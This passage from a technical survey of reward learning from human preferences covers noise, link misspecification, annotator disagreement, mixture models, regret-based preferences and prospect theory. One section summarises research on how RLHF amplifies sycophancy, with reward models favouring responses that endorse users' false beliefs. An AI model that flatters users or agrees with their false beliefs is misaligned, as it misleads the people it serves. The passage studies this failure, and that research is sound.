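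The losses for the two answers always add up to 2, so if a label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is (1 − 2η) times the loss on the correct label, plus a constant. As long as η is below one half, noise changes how much each pair counts but not which reward is best for that pair. If some reward in the allowed set orders every pair correctly, and α is very large, that reward minimizes the loss on every pair at once, with or without noise. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the minimizer is unaffected even if the error rate varies from pair to pair, which covers both lapses and close calls.

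In the limit of large α, though, the loss depends only on which trajectory has the higher reward. Every reward function that orders the pairs correctly has the same loss, so minimizing it can't recover the sizes of the reward differences. A bounded loss can also have local minima, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one.

The clearest experimental result comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The learner inferred a single reward weight, on progress along the track, from 1,429 pairs of drives labeled by lap time. Cross-entropy, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, gave a weight of 0.5, and Soft-TAC gave 7.0. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs that the reward could not order correctly. Under cross-entropy, these pairs lowered the weight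 until their effect balanced that of all the other pairs, much as lapses shrink an inferred reward.

The labels in that test followed lap times exactly, so the misfits came from an overly simple reward, not from careless people. The evidence from human labels is weaker. In the game Lunar Lander, the success rate was 70% for Soft-TAC and 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two simulated robot tasks, one result was nearly a tie and the other just missed significance.

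### What concavity preserves when only the link is wrong

A concave log-likelihood has a different advantage over a bounded loss. It can still recover the correct direction of θ when fitted with the wrong curve for how a person's choices depend on the true reward difference. This direction sets the relative weights of the features, so it determines how a linear reward ranks options.

Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, prove this under three conditions. The loss must be convex, the expected loss must have a proper minimizer, and the features must satisfy a symmetry condition. Let X be the feature difference in a randomly chosen question. Its mean is zero if the labels A and B are assigned at random. The symmetry condition is that for every θ, the average of θ·X among questions with the same true difference θ*·X is proportional to that difference:

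E[θ·X | θ*·X] = b · θ*·X, for some number b that depends on θ.

This holds if X has an elliptical distribution, one whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the center, like the normal distribution.

Let Y be the answer. The proof compares an arbitrary θ with the vector bθ*, which points along the true direction.

1. Group together all the questions with the same value of θ*·X and the same answer Y. Because Y depends on X only through θ*·X, knowing Y reveals nothing more about the rest of X. The average of θ·X within each group is therefore still b · θ*·X.
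2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each group, the average loss of θ is at least the loss at the average value of θ·X, which is the loss of bθ*.
3. Averaging over all the groups shows that bθ* fits at least as well as θ. Some best-fitting parameter therefore lies on the line through θ*.

The Bradley–Terry loss is strictly convex, so if the questions cover every direction, any θ that is not a multiple of θ* has a strictly higher loss than bθ*, and the best fit is unique. If people also choose A more often as its relative reward increases, the loss decreases from θ = 0 toward θ*, so the fit has the right sign. The second step fails for lapse likelihoods and Soft-TAC because their losses are not convex.

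For binary answers and normally distributed features, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) gives an explicit formula for the factor by which a wrong link rescales the weights. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves that for elliptical features with covariance Σ, the average of YX points along Σθ*. A learner that knows Σ can therefore find the direction of θ* without fitting a choice model.

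### Which lapses the result covers

Lapses at a constant rate only change the link function, so the theorem covers them. It also covers a lapse rate that depends on the true reward difference, as when people pay less attention to choices that hardly matter. But if annotators stop reading when responses are long, their answers depend on length as well as reward, and the first step of the proof fails. Xing's attention model has the same problem when some features are harder to notice than others.

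Real questions may also lack the required symmetry. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two features, θ* = (1, 1), and lapses 10% of the time. Half the questions vary only the first feature, by one unit, and half vary only the second, by five units. The Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of 0.89 and 0.56, because lapses distort the fit more when one option is much better than the other, as in the five-unit questions. The learner would then give up 1.3 units of the second feature for one more unit of the first, a trade the person would reject.

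Now suppose the two features vary independently in every question, with normal distributions whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The fitted weights are both about 0.55, which is too small, but their ratio is right. Unequal scales alone therefore don't distort the ratio. In the first design, the easy questions were all about the second feature, so shrinking the fitted reward differences on those questions meant shrinking that feature's weight.

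*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) bounds the error in direction for least squares when the symmetry condition fails. Whoever chooses the questions can often come close to satisfying this condition by varying all the features together. A Gaussian prior can also move the estimate away from the true direction if the features have unequal variances, because it shrinks poorly covered directions most, but this effect fades as answers accumulate.

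### A fit that reverses the average log-odds

When more than the link is wrong, the best-fitting reward can reverse the preferences behind it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when human comparisons of language model responses produce a reward that favors endorsing a user's false beliefs over correcting them. They measure bias as the log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses.

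The counterexample has two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The model produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair is compared.

| Pair | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.491 |
| a and c | 0.414 |
| a and d | 0.126 |
| b and c | 0.356 |
| b and d | 0.980 |
| c and d | 0.056 |

The average log-odds are 0.316 in favor of agreement, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the agreeing responses a mean reward 0.066 lower than the correcting ones.

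No other link function would solve the problem, because the preferences form a cycle in which most people prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. The example also depends on how one measures a tilt. If each pair is weighted by how often it occurs, people pick the correcting response in about 52% of the mixed comparisons. The average log-odds favor agreement only because b beats d 98% of the time, and log-odds give extra weight to near-unanimous choices. The fitted reward reverses the tilt in the average log-odds but agrees with the majority of votes.

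Shapira and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is impossible under certain conditions. If the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ from each other by e on average, the fitted reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus e/(δ(1 − δ)). In the counterexample δ is 0.02, so e would have to be below 0.6 percentage points to guarantee the sign of the gap. It is about 17 points, an error that comparing fitted and observed frequencies would easily reveal.

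Lapses can reverse the sign of the estimated difference in mean reward even without a cycle. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a standard correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of the comparisons overall, but the rare bad response pulls their mean reward 0.09 below that of the correction. If annotators lapse 10% of the time, the two win rates become 59% and 5.9%. Because the lapses hide how much people dislike the bad response, a Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons puts the mean reward of agreeing responses 0.05 above that of the correction.

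Shapira and colleagues compared responses that agreed with the user to responses that corrected the user, on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Part of this gap may reflect style, because the two sets of responses came from different instructions.

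### Ranking items without knowing the noise

A learner that needs only a ranking can avoid choosing a link function. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly ranks the same k items. Each utility gets independent noise from the same log-concave distribution. The learner does not know this distribution, only that its variance is at most V. The goal is a ranking that misorders only pairs whose utilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance τ.

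The method relies on a bound that converts utility gaps into probabilities. If item i is better than item j by at least τ, then i ranks above j with probability at least

1/2 + η/2, where η = min(2/3, τ/√(6V)).

For example, Plackett–Luce noise has variance π²/6, so a gap of 0.5 guarantees a probability of at least 58%. The exact probability is 62%. The algorithm collects rankings until it has estimated every pairwise frequency to within η/4. It puts i above j whenever i has beaten j more than 1/2 + η/4 of the time, and returns any ranking consistent with these decisions.

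Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about V/τ² rankings, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the person names only the top item each time, the number rises to about V/(P_min·τ²), where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. If that probability is 1%, the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many answers, because it can place an item only by seeing it win.

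A person who sometimes lapses and gives a random ranking doesn't fit the model exactly, but the full-ranking method needs little adjustment. Lapses at rate ε multiply each pairwise probability's distance from one half by 1 − ε, so none crosses one half. For small τ, increasing V by 23% allows for a 10% lapse rate. Alovisetti and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for noise that is not log-concave.

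Constant lapses also preserve rankings by average win rate, because they pull every item's rate toward one half by the same factor. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) builds leaderboards from scores defined directly by preference probabilities, including the Borda score, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. But neither these scores nor the ranking algorithm gives feature weights, so neither can predict the value of an item that nobody has compared.

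### Improving a policy by majority vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, apply the same idea to policies and skip reward inference. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and collects N comparisons of which did better. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new version wins the majority vote and in the opposite direction if it loses.

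The link function only has to be smooth, increasing, and symmetric between the two options, with a positive slope at zero. Adding a constant lapse rate ε to a Bradley–Terry link preserves these properties. The slope at zero is multiplied by 1 − ε, so the algorithm needs more votes for the same accuracy.

Majority votes about single runs can still favor the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 in 40% of runs and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. A judge who reliably picks the better run will prefer the first policy 60% of the time. Zhang and Ying reduce this problem by asking the judge to compare the average returns of batches of D runs. The gap in value that the judge might miss shrinks roughly as 1/√D, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to assess large batches accurately.

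They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with artificial judges. One judge used a logistic link and the other a linear link, in which the choice probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. Three of the competing methods assumed a logistic link for both judges. ZPG inverts that link to estimate how much better one policy is than another, online DPO trains the policy directly on preferences, and the third method fits a reward model and then optimizes it. The table gives the average return of the final policies.

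| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the judge's link changed, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. When its assumed link was correct, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO because it could use the size of each difference as well as its sign. The comparison is weak evidence of how a wrong link affects reward inference, because the reward model performed badly even with the correct link.

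## Annotators who want different things

Two careful, consistent annotators can still give opposite answers because they want different things. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators independently gave each sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the samples, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two annotators chosen at random would agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone guessed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed only about a quarter of the time.

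Much of this disagreement has causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories and traces most cases to factors such as vague tasks and the style of the responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators also disagree substantially about individual items, although small leaderboards hide this.

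Whether the likelihood stays log-concave when annotators disagree depends on how the model describes their differences and which parts of that description the learner has to estimate.

### Individual weights around a shared mean

Suppose each person has their own weights β, scattered around a population mean θ̄ with a known density g, such as a normal density with known covariance. If x_j is the features of the option a person chose in question j minus those of the option they rejected, the likelihood of all that person's answers is

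L(θ̄) = ∫ g(β − θ̄) · Π_j σ(β·x_j) dβ.

If g is log-concave, the integrand is jointly log-concave in β and θ̄, so L is log-concave in θ̄ by Prékopa's theorem. The likelihood of the whole dataset is log-concave too, however many answers each person gives.

For example, suppose A has one more unit of a feature than B, and people's weights on that feature are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Overall, people pick A 77.5% of the time. Fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model gives a weight of 1.24 because choice probabilities level off, so people with very large weights can't raise the overall rate enough to offset those with small or negative ones. Fitting a model that accounts for the correct spread of weights gives 2, and its likelihood is still log-concave.

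The density g has to be log-concave as well as known. Suppose half the people have the weight θ̄ + 3 and half have θ̄ − 3, a distribution that is not log-concave. The log-probability that a random person picks A is then −0.693 at θ̄ = 0, −0.597 at θ̄ = 1 and −0.460 at θ̄ = 2. It rises by 0.096 over the first step and 0.137 over the second, so it is not concave in θ̄.

### Distinct groups

Now suppose people belong to two equally large groups with unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂, and the learner doesn't know who belongs to which. If P_i(θ) is the Bradley–Terry probability of all of person i's answers, the likelihood is

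L(θ₁, θ₂) = Π_i [½P_i(θ₁) + ½P_i(θ₂)].

Swapping the group labels doesn't change the likelihood L, so if (a, b) is a maximum, (b, a) is another. If L were log-concave, the point halfway between them would also be a maximum. But at that point both groups have the weights (a + b)/2, so the model is a Bradley–Terry model with one set of weights. L therefore can't be log-concave when two groups fit the data better than one. The same argument works if the group sizes are also unknown, because swapping the labels swaps the sizes too.

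If two people each answer the same one-unit question ten times, and one picks A nine times and the other once, the likelihood has peaks near (2.20, −2.20) and (−2.20, 2.20). At (0, 0) it is about 1/390 of its peak height. Requiring θ₁ ≥ θ₂ removes one peak but doesn't restore concavity. By symmetry, the likelihood has zero slope at (0, 0) in the direction that separates the groups, yet it rises from there to the remaining peak, which a concave function could not do.

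The two peaks describe the same population, so an optimizer can stop at either. Averaging over the posterior is more of a problem, because with a symmetric prior the average gives both groups a weight of zero. With more groups, there can also be local peaks that describe the wrong population, for instance by splitting one real group in two and merging two others.

### Unknown spread and unknown reliability

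The learner rarely knows how widely people's weights vary. Economists who use mixed logit, a model in which weights follow a continuous distribution across the population, usually estimate the spread along with the mean. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a recent version for language models that learns a distribution of people's sensitivities to preference differences.

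With one feature, a person's weight is θ̄ + s·z, where z is a standard normal variable and s is the unknown spread. Because s multiplies the hidden variable z, the integrand is no longer jointly log-concave and Prékopa's theorem doesn't apply. The likelihood itself is not log-concave either. Since s and −s give the same population, a log-concave likelihood would be at least as high at s = 0 as at any other value, and no data could show that people differ. But for the two people above, with θ̄ = 0, the likelihood is about a hundred times as high at s = 2 as at s = 0.

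This problem is manageable if s is the only unknown part of the spread. For each fixed s, the likelihood is log-concave in θ̄, so the learner can fit θ̄ at each value of s on a grid and keep the best result. A full covariance matrix for many features has too many entries for a grid.

Annotators may also share the same weights but differ in how reliably they act on them. Liu and colleagues review models that give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, so that annotator i prefers A with probability σ(β_i θ·x), where x here is the feature difference between A and B. The likelihood is log-concave in θ if the β_i are known, but if they are unknown, β_i and θ multiply each other, and the likelihood can have several peaks that lead to quite different conclusions.

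Suppose the two people above share one weight θ and have nonnegative reliabilities β₁ and β₂ that add up to 2. The likelihood then has two equally high peaks. At one, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0 and θ = 1.10, so the first person is reliable and the second is guessing. At the other, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 2 and θ = −1.10, so the roles are reversed. The likelihood halfway between the peaks is about a fortieth of its value at either peak. Unlike a swap of group labels, the choice of peak determines whether the learner infers that people like the feature. Neither peak represents two reliable people who disagree.

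A two-stage fit avoids the multiplication. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, first trains a reward model on everyone's preferences, then holds it fixed and fits a slope and an offset for each person's ratings on a 0–100 scale. Each of these fits is an ordinary linear regression. To avoid overfitting people with few ratings, the method moves each person's slope toward the population mean, keeping a share

ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

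of their own estimate, where τ² is the variance of slopes across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. It treats the offsets in the same way.

On 1,394 annotators from the PRISM dataset, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate ones for each annotator, and 23.3 after this adjustment. Part of the gain came from the offsets alone, since it appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. The method can't correct a reward model that orders the responses wrongly, because a positive slope preserves their order, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%.

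### What pairs cannot identify

An even vote between two responses can mean that everyone is torn, that half the people firmly prefer one response and half the other, or that everyone would have declared a tie if the form had allowed it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many people answer.

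Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from noise. Let τ now be the variance across people of their expected scores, with each answer scored +1 or −1. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. If those rates are 45% and 32%, τ is 0.26. A τ of 0 would mean no lasting differences, and a τ of 1 would mean an even split between two opposing groups whose answers never change. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed, so people who remember their first answer will look firmer than they are. Letting people abstain or declare a tie identifies the remaining case.

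Their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single answers for one question to tell with 95% confidence whether τ is above a threshold 0.1 away. These figures are pessimistic. In simulations with clearer differences, 512 single answers and at most 64 repeats per question were enough, along with as many answers that allowed abstention.

The same ambiguity affects reward weights. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have weights β and half have −β. Every comparison then splits 50–50 whatever β is, so one answer per person can't reveal β, even with infinitely many people.

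Choosing the best of three options can. Let A, B and C have 1, 0 and −1 units of a feature.

| Population | Any pair | Best of three: A | Best of three: B | Best of three: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has weight 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half have weight 2, half have weight −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Few people in the divided population choose B, because it is nobody's favorite. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights if rewards are linear and the questions vary the features enough. The proof comes from earlier work in econometrics.

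*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that when each option has its own score instead of features, neither pairs nor rankings of three can identify even two groups in general. Full rankings of four or more options can, up to a swap of the labels, according to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). Features help because the same few weights apply to every question, which connects the questions more closely than separate scores do.

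*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what short rankings miss. In one population, half the people rank four responses A-B-C-D and half rank them B-A-D-C. In another, half rank them A-B-D-C and half B-A-C-D. Rankings of only two or three of the responses look the same in both populations. The difference is whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which a ranking of all four reveals. Two pairwise answers from the same person would reveal it too, if the dataset records who gave them.

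Identifying more groups of annotators requires longer rankings. Li, Wang and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that rankings of m options can't identify k groups in general when m is at most 2k − 1. In their synthetic test, a model trained on pairs sorted examples into three or four groups no better than chance. They therefore lengthen each ranking with responses generated by a language model, which they place below the ones people ranked. On one dataset, over 81% of the generated responses scored lower. But nobody ranked the added responses and their positions are assumed, so they can't replace asking people to rank more options.

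### Fitting a mixture

The standard way to fit a known number of groups is expectation–maximization, which repeats two steps:

1. Using the current weights, compute the probability that each person belongs to each group.
2. Refit each group's weights to everyone's answers, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to that group.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and have weights of 2 and −2 on one feature. If a person picks A over B once when A has one more unit of that feature, the probability that they belong to the first group is 0.88. If they pick A in all three of three such questions, it is 0.998. Linking answers by person makes the first step much more informative. The second step fits a weighted Bradley–Terry model for each group, which is a concave problem.

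Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak. If both groups start with the same weights, every annotator is equally likely to belong to either, and the groups never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues use this method to train a separate language model for each group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that the method adds considerable complexity and lacks guarantees.

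Another approach recovers concavity by changing what the learner optimizes. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, estimate the whole distribution G of weights in the population, without fixing the number of groups. The probability of choosing A is then

p_G(x) = ∫ σ(β·x) dG(β),

which is linear in G. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so the log-likelihood is concave in G.

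This is consistent with the label-swapping argument because averaging means something different here. The average of two distributions is a population that contains the groups from both, each at half its former size. The points (2.20, −2.20) and (−2.20, 2.20) represent the same distribution, so their average is that distribution again and there is no valley between them.

The fitted probabilities for the questions in the data are unique, but more than one distribution may produce them. For example, the mirror-image populations that pairs cannot distinguish have the same likelihood. Li, Zhang and Bing prove that single answers can identify a finite number of groups under certain conditions, which must exclude such mirror images.

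They also bound the error in the choice probabilities. If the questions and the weights are bounded, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to (log n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of answers and d the number of features. When d is small, this is close to the best possible rate. But with five features, (log n)^6/n stays above 1 until n reaches about 24 million, so the bound is of little use for smaller datasets, even if the true error is small.

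To compute the estimate, the algorithm represents G by many particles, each with a set of reward weights and a share of the population. It alternates between moving the particles to increase the likelihood and choosing the best shares for their current positions. Only the second step is concave. With enough randomly placed particles, the likelihood still converges to the global maximum with high probability, and the shortfall after t rounds is at most C/(t + c) for some constants C and c. The theorem doesn't give a practical formula for how many particles are enough, because the number depends on the data.

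### What a pooled reward represents

Most reward learning fits one Bradley–Terry model to all annotators' answers. The likelihood is log-concave, so the fitted reward is stable, but it is not generally the average of what people want. If each option has its own reward and every pair appears equally often, the best fit matches each option's average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the model ranks the options by Borda score.

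The Borda ranking of two options can depend on which other options are present. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A, and everyone answers consistently. If A and B are the only options, A gets the higher reward because a majority prefers it. With all three, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B overtakes A because nobody ranks it last. Choosing B may be a sensible compromise, but it results from a voting rule that the designer didn't deliberately choose.

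The pooled reward also gives little extra weight to strong preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, the average reward favors B by 2.2. But preferences of 3 and 10 units both produce nearly certain choices, so A wins 57% of the votes and the pooled model favors A by 0.29. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that it isn't clear whether models trained this way satisfy users even on average.

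Features that people disagree about lose influence too. Suppose everyone gives one feature a weight of 2, while weights on a second feature average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If each question varies one feature by one unit, the pooled model infers weights of 2 and 1.24. It underestimates the average weight on the second feature even though it fits every choice probability exactly.

Learning the average reward requires some information about who gave which answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even linking two answers from the same annotator can improve training. But the average also depends on how one compares rewards across people. Someone who almost always picks A may want it much more than others do, or may answer with less noise, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a larger reward difference. Instead of averaging, Chidambaram and colleagues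 look for a policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group. This protects small groups, but it still measures regret in units that depend on how consistently each group answers.

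## Choices shaped by plans, reference points and the other options

A careful person with stable preferences can still make choices that a sum of rewards doesn't explain. They may judge a route by where it leads as well as by what happens along it, or dislike a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain. A designer who knows about such a habit can include it in the model, but the likelihood may then no longer be log-concave. Leaving it out may bias the inferred reward.

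### Judging a route by where it leads

Learners often ask people to compare short segments of behavior rather than whole trajectories. The usual model adds up the rewards within each segment and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two sums. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. Suppose every step in a grid gives a reward of −1, and one segment takes two steps toward the goal while another takes two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

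To test which model fits better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40–50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

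The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave. Neither model predicts single answers well, partly because each report of "no preference" adds at least 0.69 to any model's total loss. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

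K(θ*) is the human model's own error. The researchers had taught people the reward, so the gap of 0.05 also estimates how much larger this error is under the summed-reward model than under the regret model when each uses its best noise level.

### Why regret can break log-concavity

In a deterministic environment, let R be the total reward within a segment, s its first state and e its last. The log-odds of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 are

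[R₁ + V(e₁) − V(s₁)] − [R₂ + V(e₂) − V(s₂)],

where V is the value of a state under the best possible play. V is convex in θ because it is a maximum of linear functions, and here it appears with both signs. The function log σ is concave and increasing, so the log-likelihood is concave whenever the log-odds are. The terms that can spoil this are V(e₁) and V(s₂), which enter with a plus sign.

Suppose both segments start in the same state and contain no reward until their last step. The first stops at a fork between destinations worth θ and 10 − θ, and the second finishes the task with a reward of 6. The log-odds of preferring the first are max(θ, 10 − θ) − 6, which gives the same two-peaked likelihood as the single action "up" in the earlier gridworld. If the person prefers the second segment, the log-odds change sign and the likelihood is log-concave.

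A designer can avoid the problem by showing only complete trajectories that start in the same state. The state values then cancel, and Knox and colleagues note that the regret model reduces to the summed-reward model. Short segments take people less time to compare, but they reintroduce the values of the states where the segments are cut.

If the environment involves chance, regret is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps, so it measures the quality of decisions regardless of luck. A person who judges this way prefers declining a bad lottery ticket to buying one that happens to win. The values still enter with both signs, and now the preference likelihood need not be log-concave even for complete trajectories.

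Fitting the regret model also takes a lot of computation, because V changes with θ. Knox and colleagues approximate V by choosing a set of plans in advance and favoring whichever is worth most under the current θ. Each plan's value is linear in θ, so the likelihood would be log-concave if the set had only one plan, but with several it can have local peaks.

### Expecting less than perfect play

When people compare segments, they may judge an action by what they expect this particular machine to do next, rather than assume perfect play, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. For example, a road along a cliff is a good choice for an expert driver but not for a clumsy one.

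In one experiment, some participants watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, others watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis covered 138 people, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the result may not hold for ordinary, less confident answers.

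This habit can make the likelihood easier to handle. If people expect a fixed policy that doesn't depend on θ, the value of every state under that policy is linear in θ. The log-odds are then linear in θ too, so the likelihood is log-concave, even for short segments and with chance events. But the learner has to know which policy people expect, and the study suggests that a single video can change that expectation.

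### Mistaking regret for reward

Most learners fit the summed-reward model even if people judge by regret. The learner assigns a number g to each step and sets the log-odds of a preference equal to the difference between the two sums of g. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when preferences follow regret, the g that fits them is the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others.

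The log-likelihood is concave in g because the log-odds are linear in g. The learner gets this concavity by ignoring the requirement that the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero. The advantage functions that meet this requirement do not form a convex set. With two actions, (0, −1) and (−1, 0) both meet it, but their average (−0.5, −0.5) does not.

Treating the advantage as a reward does little harm in the same environment. The best action in each state gets the highest immediate reward, so the best plan stays the same. However, estimation errors can give a loop of actions a positive total reward, and an agent that maximizes the sum may then repeat the loop forever. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, g, in each state avoids this.

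The advantage transfers badly to other environments because it depends on the old plan. Suppose turning left leads to a bridge and then a reward of 10, while turning right gives a reward of 6 at once. The advantages are 0 for left and −4 for right. If the left turn later becomes a dead end, a machine that uses the old advantages will still turn left and get no reward, while a machine that had learned the true reward would turn right.

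### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways to do this in the delivery task without changing the reward people had learned. In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's summed reward or regret. In another, people learned to calculate these values themselves. A third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

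| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

The tests compared individual answers, but answers from the same person are not independent, so the evidence from groups of nine or ten people is weaker than the p-values suggest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to a new task because calculating regret is tiring. The untrained group already answered more in line with regret, which also left less room for improvement.

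A designer who wants a log-concave likelihood can use the summed-reward model, and teaching people to compare summed rewards reduces that model's error. But the rewards learned from these people led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to differences between rewards that the model can't detect.

Knox and colleagues describe how summed-reward and regret preferences differ when the same constant is added to every step's reward. Under the summed-reward model, the constant changes the sums for two equally long segments by the same amount, so no choice probability changes. But it can change the best plan if a task can end early. If each step's reward is −1, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly, but if it is +1, the best plan is to avoid the goal and keep moving. The summed-reward likelihood is log-concave but flat in this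 direction, so it can't distinguish the two rewards. The regret likelihood can, though it may have several peaks. Knox and colleagues prove that regret preferences identify the set of optimal policies, given unlimited answers about every pair of segments.

### Gains and losses

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe the value of an outcome x by

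v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The 2.25 represents loss aversion, and the exponent 0.88 diminishing sensitivity, which makes the step from a loss of 10 to a loss of 11 matter less than the step from 0 to 1. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The typical student treated an even chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $42, and would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $202. When the chance of a loss was at least one half, 87% of choices favored the risk.

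The sample was small, but later evidence supports the general pattern. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the choices from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items. Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) and found an average loss aversion of 1.955, somewhat below 2.25.

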